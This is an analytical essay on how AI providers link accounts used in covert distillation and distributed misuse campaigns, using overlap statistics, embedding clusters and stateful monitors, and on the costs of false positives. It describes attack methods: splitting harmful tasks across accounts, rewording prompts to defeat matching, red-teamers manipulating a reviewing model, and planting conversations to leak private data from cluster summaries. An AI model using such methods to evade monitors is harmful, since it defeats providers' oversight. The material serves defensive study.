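Operators can sometimes vary account details cheaply. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* presents an index of what suppliers charge to verify a fake account by text message. The average was $0.10 for X, so verifying as many accounts as Ichikawa and colleagues found would cost about $73,000. The average for WhatsApp was $1.02. Across platforms, the price was $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification.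 A different phone number for each account is therefore weak evidence that the accounts have different owners. However, cheap numbers often carry metadata showing that they came from a bulk supplier.

Choosing features depends on how common they are among honest accounts as well as how hard they are to change, because some features that an operator cannot easily change are also common among honest accounts. The table combines the cases discussed so far. Its ratings of difficulty are rough judgements, since none of these studies compared how hard the features are to change.

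| Feature | Cost of varying it | Innocent reasons to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | very low, since a model can reword text | stock phrases, use of the same model |
| Time of posting | low, unless the campaign needs a sudden burst | news events |
| Phone number | often cents per account | few |
| Prompt format that the operator's software needs | moderate, since the software must change too | public templates, shared applications |
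| Page that the campaign wants people to visit | high, though redirects can disguise it | sincere supporters |
| Person or cause that the campaign promotes or attacks | very high, since changing it changes the campaign | anyone with the same opinion |

The most useful features are hard for operators to vary and rarely shared by honest accounts. The fixed prompt in the Alibaba campaign, which stayed in use after one pool of accounts was banned, was one such feature, provided that no public source contained it. The cause an operation promotes is the hardest feature to change, but a test based mainly on causes would also flag political movements.

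An investigator can separately test the features that are hard to vary, as with the popularity bands described earlier. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 features are hard to vary, and A has 8 of them and B has 6. If all four of the features they share are in this set, the p-value is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ from the plain test. This is low enough to link A and B among 1,000 accounts, even after the investigator halves the Bonferroni threshold to allow for a second test on the features that are easy to vary. The investigator must decide which features are hard to vary before looking at the overlaps, or the p-value will be too small.

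## Can comparing the meaning of requests find what exact features miss?

If an operator has a model reword every prompt, the exact matches that the hypergeometric test counts may disappear, but the prompts still ask for the same thing. A provider can look for this similarity by comparing what requests mean.

### How texts become clusters

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent what texts mean, come from a neural network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example:

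| Request | Embedding |
|---|---|
| "Write a comment by a nurse in Ohio complaining about fuel prices" | (0.8, 0.6) |
| "Draft a post where a Texas farmer moans about the cost of petrol" | (0.6, 0.8) |
| "Find the error in this spreadsheet formula" | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, so we can find the cosine similarity of two lists by multiplying the numbers in the same positions and adding the results. The similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 for the first two requests and 0 for the first and third. The first two requests share no five-word sequence, so an exact comparison would treat them as unrelated.

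A provider can then group many requests into clusters whose embeddings are close together. The best-known method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic has used to group conversations with Claude. A model first summarises each conversation without private details. The system then clusters the embeddings of those summaries with k-means, and a model gives each cluster a readable title for analysts. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

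Clio led Anthropic to ban a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Anthropic later said it had also used Clio in other misuse investigations. But the 94% figure measures how well Clio sorts topics, and two accounts can ask about the same topic without having the same operator. To protect privacy, Clio also discards clusters that come from only a few accounts, so it could miss a small campaign.

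### A monitor that compares accounts as requests arrive

Clio groups a batch of past conversations. To stop misuse as it happens, a provider has to compare each new request with earlier ones before the model answers. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor to catch people who split a forbidden cybersecurity task over several accounts so that each conversation looks harmless.

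The monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. A language model reads the request and its conversation, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. The monitor computes an embedding and compares it with the centre of every existing cluster. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly. Otherwise, the request starts a new cluster.
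3. The cluster stores its suspicious requests in order of their scores, and counts exact duplicates once.
4. If the new request has a high score, or if the cluster has gathered enough suspicious requests from other accounts, a second model reads the most suspicious ones together. It then allows or refuses the new request.

A cluster has enough evidence when its highest few scores add up to more than a set limit and each is above a minimum. For example, scores of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5 might each be too low to justify a review on their own, but their sum of 1.35 could be enough.

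Comparing a new request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every stored conversation. With a million stored conversations in 5,000 clusters, each new request needs 5,000 comparisons instead of a million.

The second model receives a summary of the cluster and a list of excerpts, each with a score and a session identifier. Its instructions are to treat similar offensive steps in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and not to refuse requests just because they mention software vulnerabilities.

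### How much did the clusters help?

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic that mixed harmful conversations from 50 tasks with 10 or 100 times as many benign ones, taken from collections of coding and web-browsing sessions. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. They compared the monitor with a standard one that used the same language model but read each conversation separately.

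| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With clusters | 85.0% | 4.30% |

In the larger test, when both monitors caught 85% of campaigns, the monitor with clusters refused half as many benign conversations as the one without. It also caught campaigns about 30% earlier, after 25.4 harmful steps instead of 37.2. Part of this gain comes from catching more campaigns, because a missed campaign is counted as caught at its last step. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests, since few requests go to the second model.

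Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows, but the figures above do not show this clearly. The gap in campaigns caught was 6 to 12 percentage points in the smaller test and 11 in the larger one. The task was harder in the larger test, where the monitor had to refuse 4.30% of benign conversations to catch 85% of campaigns, compared with about 3% for a similar result in the smaller test.

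The rule for sending clusters to the second model may be part of the reason. Suppose 1% of benign requests get a moderately high suspicion score, and three such requests trigger a review. A cluster of 50 benign requests would be reviewed about 1% of the time, and a cluster of 1,000 almost always. This is the multiple testing problem again, which a fixed limit does not correct. The second model can still clear these clusters, but reviewing more innocent clusters gives it more chances to make a mistake.

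Even the lowest error rate in the table would be a problem for a large provider. At 1.47%, the monitor would interrupt 14,700 of every million benign conversations. If the errors were independent, more than half of customers with 50 benign conversations would have at least one interrupted. The benign traffic may also have included few security professionals, whose work looks most like the attacks.

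Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, using 1,159 user identities and with full access to its scores and cluster assignments. They tended to reuse variants of the same attack when they changed accounts, which made them easier to catch. The monitor flagged requests more often as related text built up in other sessions, which also helped it catch attacks that were not split across accounts. Adding text to a single conversation stopped having this effect after the first few thousand tokens (word fragments). The monitor caught 528 (82%) of the 644 sessions in which testers tried to manipulate the second model.

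The testers also found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to consult several nearby clusters and to show the second model only the most suspicious entries. They say the monitor still does not solve distributed misuse.

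### Can an encoder learn to group requests by purpose?

Ordinary embeddings group texts mostly by topic, but the parts of one harmful project may have different topics. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model to group requests by purpose instead. Training moved parts of the same harmful project closer together and pushed benign requests away from them. It did not pull benign requests towards each other, because that could have squeezed ordinary coding, writing and chat into a small area close to the harmful clusters.

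The TwinGate system uses no account data. For each request, it first uses an ordinary embedding to look for a nearly identical earlier request. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it uses the trained embedding and blocks the request if any earlier one is close enough.

The dataset had 3.62 million requests, including parts of about 8,700 harmful projects. TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of the harmful projects that were not in the training data, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. When it required three similar earlier requests instead of one, it caught only 51% of projects.

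TwinGate decides whether to block a request, but does not identify which accounts belong together. Because it copies earlier decisions, a single mistake can also affect every customer who later sends nearly the same request.

### How does this compare with the hypergeometric test?

| | Hypergeometric test | Clustering monitor of Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | features that two accounts share | requests with similar meanings |
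| What it needs | a feature universe and a null model that fits | an embedding model, suspicion scores, and sample traffic for setting limits |
| Effect of rewording | can remove the match | often small |
| Requests that look harmless | count like any other feature | add little evidence |
| What a threshold means | how often chance would link two accounts, if the null model fits | how close or suspicious requests must be, with error rates measured on sample traffic |
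| What an analyst can show | the shared features and a p-value | similar requests and a model's decision |

The monitor is poorly suited to detecting covert distillation because it depends on suspicion scores. In the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, hundreds of accounts sent variations of a harmless-looking prompt. An embedding would probably place these in the same cluster, but if each request scored near zero, the cluster would never reach the second model. The hypergeometric test can link such accounts if they share enough separate features, because it doesn't depend on whether those features are suspicious.

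The Bonferroni threshold limits the chance of a false link, as long as the null model fits, but a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.8 sets no such limit. The same two texts may score 0.8 with one embedding model and 0.6 with another, so an investigator has to test a cut-off on sample traffic to find out how often it causes errors.

Measuring the error rate on a sample of real traffic can be an advantage, because real traffic includes students with the same assignment and people who copied the same template, which a simple null model leaves out. If the sample is realistic, the measured error rate may be more reliable than a p-value, but it becomes outdated as customers change how they use the model.

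The hypergeometric test makes a flag easier to explain. For accounts A and B in the running example, an analyst can list the four shared features and say that about one in 22,600 random pairs would overlap that much by chance. A reviewer can then check whether any of the four came from a public source. With an embedding, the analyst can show that two requests are similar but cannot explain what any of the embedding's numbers means. In the monitor of Brown and colleagues, the second model outputs only a score and a decision. A provider could also ask it for reasons, but those might not be what caused the decision.

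### Using clusters as features

A provider can combine the two methods by giving each cluster a column in the account-feature table. An account has the feature if at least one of its requests falls in the cluster. Mannocci and colleagues describe a similar step in research on social media, where researchers can turn a network of similar posts into a network of the accounts that wrote them.

Suppose the 10,000 features in the running example are clusters. A has requests in 50 of them and B in 40, and they share four. The p-value is 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, as before, but the matching requests no longer need to share any words. The test could also link harmless-looking accounts that the monitor would ignore. No provider appears to have published a trial of this combination.

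The clusters have to be narrow, because a cluster for "web development" would match a large share of customers. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) clustered public tweets together only if their cosine similarity was above 0.82, which still allowed for paraphrases, and also set a minimum cluster size. A provider should set its minimum by the number of accounts, since one account can fill a cluster by repeating itself.

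If a method compares requests only with a cluster's centre, the cluster may be looser than its cut-off suggests. Two texts that each have a similarity of 0.82 to the centre can have a similarity as low as 0.34 to each other (2 × 0.82² − 1).

Rewording becomes less of a problem, but the assumptions of the hypergeometric test return:

- **Equal popularity.** Some clusters attract far more accounts than others, so the provider still needs popularity bands or a null model that accounts for popularity, such as the one Silva and colleagues used for hashtags.
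- **A fixed universe.** The similarity cut-off now determines *N*, and so strongly affects the p-value. Narrower clusters make a match more meaningful, but they may also separate two versions of the same prompt.
- **Independent features.** Neighbouring clusters tend to occur in the same accounts. If the provider places each request in its three nearest clusters, a single match can count as three. With A and B still in 50 and 40 clusters, the p-value would fall from 0.18 to 0.0010. Each request should therefore count towards only one cluster, and requests from the same conversation may need merging.
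- **Independent accounts.** Two customers who follow the same news event may now match even if they use different words. Antonakaki and Ioannidis saw a similar effect on Telegram, where a detector that compared meaning flagged real channels with similar views.

The clusters also come from the same data that the investigator wants to test. K-means always returns the number of clusters it is set to find, whether or not anyone is coordinating. Iannucci and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that group similar social media accounts. Finding a cluster is therefore not evidence of coordination, and the test has to show that two accounts share more clusters than expected.

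The provider should finalize the clusters before checking which accounts share them. If it adjusts the cut-off until two suspected accounts match, the p-value will be too small. It also needs a snapshot of the clusters, because a live monitor keeps creating and merging them. But a snapshot from before a campaign began may contain no cluster for the campaign's requests. Clustering the current requests without using account information would avoid this problem.

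Another option is to use clusters only to find candidate accounts, then test those accounts on different evidence, such as links or payment details. Similar wording would be a poor choice for that test because the accounts became candidates by sending similar requests.

### What do misuse-monitoring benchmarks measure?

Recent benchmarks test whether a monitor can recognise a harmful user, conversation or project but, unlike the Twitter datasets, do not test whether it groups the right accounts together.

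Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much a strong, safety-trained model helps an attacker who already has a weaker model without safeguards, and how easily a provider could detect the attacker's requests. They started with 4,800 candidate questions and kept only those that were too hard for the weak models and that the safety-trained model refused. This left 50 questions in biology and some in cybersecurity.

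For detection, they simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests and kept each user's most suspicious requests, up to 30. A model read these together and labelled the user as harmful or benign. With the larger of two models, the AUC rose from 0.71 when classifying single requests to 0.86 when classifying users. With the smaller model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The method assumes that the provider can already trace all of a person's requests to one user, which is what linking accounts is meant to make possible.

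*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) focuses on timing. The benchmark has about 6,200 records of AI agents at work and compares 17 monitor configurations. In some records a user splits up a harmful task, and in others a harmful instruction is hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email.

Each harmful record has a window that starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. When allowed to flag up to 10% of benign records, one monitor caught 96% of the split tasks, but its first flag was in the window in only 17% of them. The best monitor on this measure reached 50%. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often while the agent was doing preparatory work that caused no direct harm.

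These results probably depend somewhat on how the benchmark was made, since a single model wrote all the agents' actions and language models marked where the harm began. Each record covers one conversation, so the benchmark doesn't test detection of accounts that work together. A version for groups could measure how many requests a campaign completes before the provider links its accounts.

Another weakness of many tests is that their benign traffic has little to do with the attack, so a monitor can do well just by recognising the topic. To address this, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, built 91 harmful programming tasks and collected 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces of code. A monitor could block no more than 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

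One monitor the researchers tested was an adaptation of the clustering monitor that used only requests and account groupings, not the agents' actions. Its score distinguished requests for the relevant code from unrelated traffic with an AUC of 0.97. But the AUC for distinguishing attackers' requests from benign requests for the same code was 0.50, after the researchers removed an opening passage that only the benign requests had. The monitor blocked nothing at the threshold chosen in advance, and TwinGate also blocked nothing.

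The researchers made the comparison deliberately hard. They took equivalent requests and varied which one counted as the attacker's, so the wording could not identify the attacker. Real attackers may be less careful, like the testers who reused their own variants. But the researchers also prove that requests alone cannot always reveal whether separate accounts serve one operator.

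## What may a provider conclude, and do, about a flagged group?

When a test flags a group of accounts, the provider still has to work out what connects them and then decide how to treat their users, because a small p-value is not enough to answer either question.

### Two groups with the same p-value

Suppose the test flags two groups of ten accounts in a provider's logs. In both groups, every pair shares six features and has a p-value of 3.9 × 10⁻⁸. One person runs the first group and uses it to write political comments under the names of invented local residents. The second group belongs to the staff of a translation agency, who all use the agency's prompt templates.

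To get from the p-value to misuse, the provider has to establish four separate claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Comment writer | Translation agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overlap is surprising under the null model | a p-value that passes the correction for multiple tests | true | true |
| The accounts are connected | shared features that come from separate messages and from no public source | true | true |
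| The accounts have one operator | payment, device and login records | true | true, because the agency controls them |
| The accounts are misusing the model | what the requests ask for and how the customer uses the outputs | true | false |

Only the last claim is false for the agency. For customers of a single writing app, the third claim is already false, because the app connects them but each customer controls their own account. A smaller p-value would not help in either case, since it only makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

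Finding the operator usually takes account records as well as text. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic used request metadata to trace accounts to individual researchers at the company. But shared infrastructure can be misleading, because one reseller's accounts may serve several companies. Some of the proxy accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A reseller that looks independent may also belong to the company that wants the outputs. According to Anthropic, MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company that had no obvious link to MiniMax.

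Misuse is even harder to establish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lists five common methods of covert distillation, including asking a model to write out its reasoning, criticise someone else's reasoning, or grade answers and explain the grades. All five have benign uses, so a university team testing a grading tool could send much the same prompts from ten accounts. Whether the prompts are misuse depends on what the customer does with the outputs, which a provider rarely sees. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, was an exception because it used Claude to write its distillation pipeline.

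Even if all four claims are true of a group, some of the people whose requests pass through it may be innocent. Anthropic found that in ten days Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 requests from customers of its Kimi models to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Those customers did not know they were using Claude.

### Why a p-value is not the probability of innocence

Suppose ten of 1,000 accounts are coordinated. They form 45 of the 499,500 pairs, or about one in 11,100. The investigator links every pair with at least four shared features. This finds 36 of the 45 coordinated pairs, but also links the 22 or so chance pairs calculated earlier. About 22 of the 58 links, or 38%, are therefore wrong, although each has a p-value of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ or less.

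The p-value is the share of unrelated pairs that overlap this much. The investigator wants to know the share of pairs with this much overlap that are unrelated. Bayes' rule connects the two:

odds that a link is true = (odds before the test) × (chance of linking a coordinated pair) ÷ (chance of linking an unrelated pair)

Here, this gives 1/11,100 × 0.8 ÷ (4.4 × 10⁻⁵), or about 1.6, which matches 36 true links to 22 false ones. The p-value threshold supplies only the last number in the formula. If the odds before the test change, so does the answer:

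| Coordinated accounts among 1,000 | True pairs | True pairs found, at 80% | Chance pairs | Share of links that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 22 | 90% |
| 10 | 45 | 36 | 22 | 38% |
| 31 | 465 | 372 | 22 | 6% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 3,960 | 22 | 0.6% |

A provider does not know which row applies to it, but it can estimate this by thoroughly investigating a random sample of links.

The share of false positives is higher when counted by account instead of by link. The 22 chance pairs involve about 43 innocent accounts, while the 36 true links all connect the same ten accounts. If the provider banned every linked account, about 81% of the banned accounts would be innocent.

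But this scatter also makes the chance links easy to remove. If the investigator keeps only accounts that belong to a triangle (three accounts that are all linked to each other), the coordinated group should remain, and the expected number of chance triangles is only about 0.00001. The translation agency would also remain, because its accounts are just as densely linked.

### How much error can each response bear?

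Let *q* be the probability that a flagged account is innocent, *B* the benefit of acting against a guilty account, and *H* the harm of acting against an innocent one. Acting does more good than harm on average if (1 − *q*) × *B* is greater than *q* × *H*, which means:

*q* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If a wrongful ban does 99 times as much harm as a correct ban does good, the provider should ban an account only if the probability of innocence is below 1%. The ratios in this table are rough judgements, but they show how the limit tightens as the responses become more severe:

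| Response | What an honest user loses | Assumed *H* ÷ *B* | Highest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | some privacy, once | 1/9 | 90% |
| Closer monitoring | privacy over a longer period | 1 | 50% |
| Identity check | time, and a copy of an identity document | 4 | 20% |
| Temporary limit on use | some of their work | 19 | 5% |
| Ban | access, and tools built on it | 99 | 1% |

By this standard, a list in which 81% of the accounts are innocent justifies only human review. Reviewing all 53 accounts for 15 minutes each would take about 13 hours. In a search of a million accounts, the same rule would flag 22 million pairs by chance, which is too many for any team to review, so the provider would need a stricter threshold even for review.

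Suppose the provider then keeps only dense groups, and half of them are harmless, like the agency. That is the highest error rate that would justify closer monitoring. If reviewers confirm every harmful group but also wrongly confirm one harmless group in 20, about 5% of the remaining accounts are innocent. This would justify a temporary limit, but a ban would need further evidence, such as payment records.

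Monitoring can also supply that evidence. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But the misuse continues while the provider waits to act. If the likely harm is severe, *B* is larger, and a provider can justify a temporary limit on weaker evidence.

An honest user who has no accepted identity document may lose their account if the provider requires an identity check. Anthropic can require a check after signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. OpenAI may deactivate an account whose owner does not complete a required check. Passing a check is also only limited evidence of innocence, since every member of the comment writer's group could have a bought identity.

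Social media research supports mild, temporary measures at this stage. *Account Creation Bursts Suggest Influence Campaign Coordination* (Bellutta, 2023) uses Twitter data on the 2020 US elections to identify more than 100 days or periods, over ten years, when unusually many accounts were created. Accounts from these bursts were more likely to be bots, to use similar hashtags and to link to misinformation sites. Bellutta nevertheless argues that a burst alone cannot justify suspension, and suggests that a platform could temporarily show the accounts' posts to fewer people while it collects more evidence, then add or remove sanctions based on what it finds. A provider could use temporary usage limits in the same way.

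Mistakes about groups also affect many people at once. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at a company called Belo, whose staff relied on Claude for their daily work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not say in its notice which rule the company had broken. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was a false positive. The article does not report what triggered the suspension, which may have had nothing to do with comparing accounts. But the case gives an idea of the disruption the translation agency would face if a provider treated its overlap as proof of misuse.

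Some safeguards avoid the problem because they apply to everyone. For example, Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, which makes the transcripts less useful for training a competitor whether or not Anthropic has identified the distiller.

### Should a provider secretly give worse answers?

Another response is to subtly alter answers without telling the user. US security agencies have recommended this for requests that are very likely to be malicious distillation, according to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026).

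A provider should tolerate even fewer mistakes when it subtly degrades answers than when it bans accounts, although degrading them seems milder. An honest customer who loses access knows about it and can complain, but one who gets subtly worse answers may put faulty code into a product without suspecting the cause. The provider also learns less about its mistakes, because nobody appeals against a measure they don't know about.

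The intended targets may well notice such countermeasures. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes Chinese companies using sophisticated quality checks to detect them, but a small business is unlikely to have anything similar.

### What providers publish about review and appeals

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company combines automated detection with human review, and that its responses include warnings, access limits and termination. A warning is a notice and does not suspend the account. Users can appeal, but much of the process is discretionary. OpenAI "may" review flagged content, give reasons for a decision and reassess it. The page gives no figures for appeals.

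Anthropic does publish figures. The table combines those in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* with Anthropic's figures for the previous half-year:

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
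| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. None of these percentages is an error rate. The 0.37% would be the error rate only if everyone wrongly banned had appealed and won. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, the error rate would be at least 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. That is probably far too high, because someone running 5,000 throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal. Anthropic could narrow the range by having reviewers recheck a random sample of bans. The figures also cover bans for every reason, so they do not show how often Anthropic is wrong about groups.

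If a person spent five minutes reviewing each ban, reviewing all 11.4 million would take 950,000 hours, or about 900 people working full-time for six months. A provider could reserve human review for cases where a mistake would do the most harm, such as accounts with a long history or many colleagues.

Anthropic's help page describes an appeal form for banned users and a separate button for members of an organisation that the company has paused because of unusual activity. The separate button is useful because a member's own account can be in good standing while the organisation is paused. But an honest member of a flagged group cannot explain an overlap without knowing what the accounts share. The provider could disclose the kind of evidence, for example "the same prompt template and payment card", without revealing the threshold, and the translation agency could then easily explain the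 overlap.

### Sharing indicators with other companies

A campaign may use several providers, and the September advisory describes Chinese companies doing this so that no single provider would detect them. The news site MeriTalk lists wider information sharing among model providers, cloud platforms and access resellers as one of the agencies' three recommended steps.

Some AI companies already share information about threats. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that its members signed in March 2025. Under it, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI may share information about vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and threats, including likely attackers and technical indicators, but may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving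 misuse detection. In a progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum confirms that members have exchanged such information and says it plans to include non-member companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to share information about covert distillation, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

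Anthropic's fake dating app case shows why this helps. The operation used other companies' models for tasks besides conversation, so Anthropic sent its findings to those companies. It also gave Apple and Google details of the publishers behind the apps.

Sharing can spread mistakes too. Suppose one provider wrongly flags the translation agency and shares its payment details, and a second provider bans the agency as a result. If the first provider counts that ban as confirmation, a single mistake looks like two independent findings. The Forum's brief describes no way for a customer to have a wrong indicator withdrawn. Providers could reduce the risk by stating which of the four claims they have established, giving each indicator an expiry date, and treating another provider's report as grounds for review but never for a ban.

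### What does monitoring cost honest users?

To compare accounts, a provider has to process the requests of all its customers, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Investigating a group that really is harmful can also expose outsiders' confidential information. In requests that Moonshot forwarded, Anthropic found an engineer's internal code and working login details for several major Chinese companies.

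Summaries of clusters can leak private information, even though they are meant to protect it. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Anthropic's Clio by adding conversations designed to make a cluster's summary reveal details about one person. In tests on invented medical chats, they recovered the person's illness in up to 65% of cases, knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom.

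Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. An outside audit of a pilot programme for external researchers, which Anthropic presented in August 2026, failed to reidentify any users. Annamalai and colleagues respond that the audit did not consider attackers who can both plant conversations and read the resulting summaries. The attack works only if the attacker sees the summaries, so publishing them is riskier than showing them to a few investigators.

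False links will also probably affect some customers more than others. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 accounts belong to people who share a first language and use the same stock translations, and any two of them have a 1% chance of a false link. This adds only about 12 false links to the usual 22, but each of the 50 people now has about a 41% chance of at least one false link, compared with 4% for everyone else. The Telegram detectors that flagged some political perspectives far more than others had the same fault. A provider should therefore measure error rates separately for each language and type of customer before it acts on any link.

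The argument for monitoring widely is that narrower monitoring would miss many of these campaigns. If a provider compares only accounts that already look suspicious, it will miss a distillation campaign whose prompts all look harmless. The provider also needs data from honest accounts to know which features are common. The harm can reach people who never used the model, such as the 25,000 or more who talked with invented personas on the dating apps.

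A system that can find any group of people who write alike can find dissidents as easily as fraudsters. Providers also do not fully control who uses their records. Legal requests from governments may cover the content of conversations, according to Anthropic's transparency page. People who know that a provider compares their requests with everyone else's may stop asking about their health or their politics. Business customers who negotiate zero data retention can avoid much of the scrutiny, so most of it falls on ordinary users.

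These objections apply more strongly to reading requests widely than to comparing them. The hypergeometric test depends only on whether two features are the same, so software can use a secret key to replace each feature with a code before counting overlaps. The provider can use the codes only for this test and delete them after a few weeks. A government could still demand the key, but no employee has to read a request until the test has flagged a group. In the example with 1,000 accounts, analysts would then open only the records of the ten coordinated accounts and of any harmless group as tightly linked as the translation agency.
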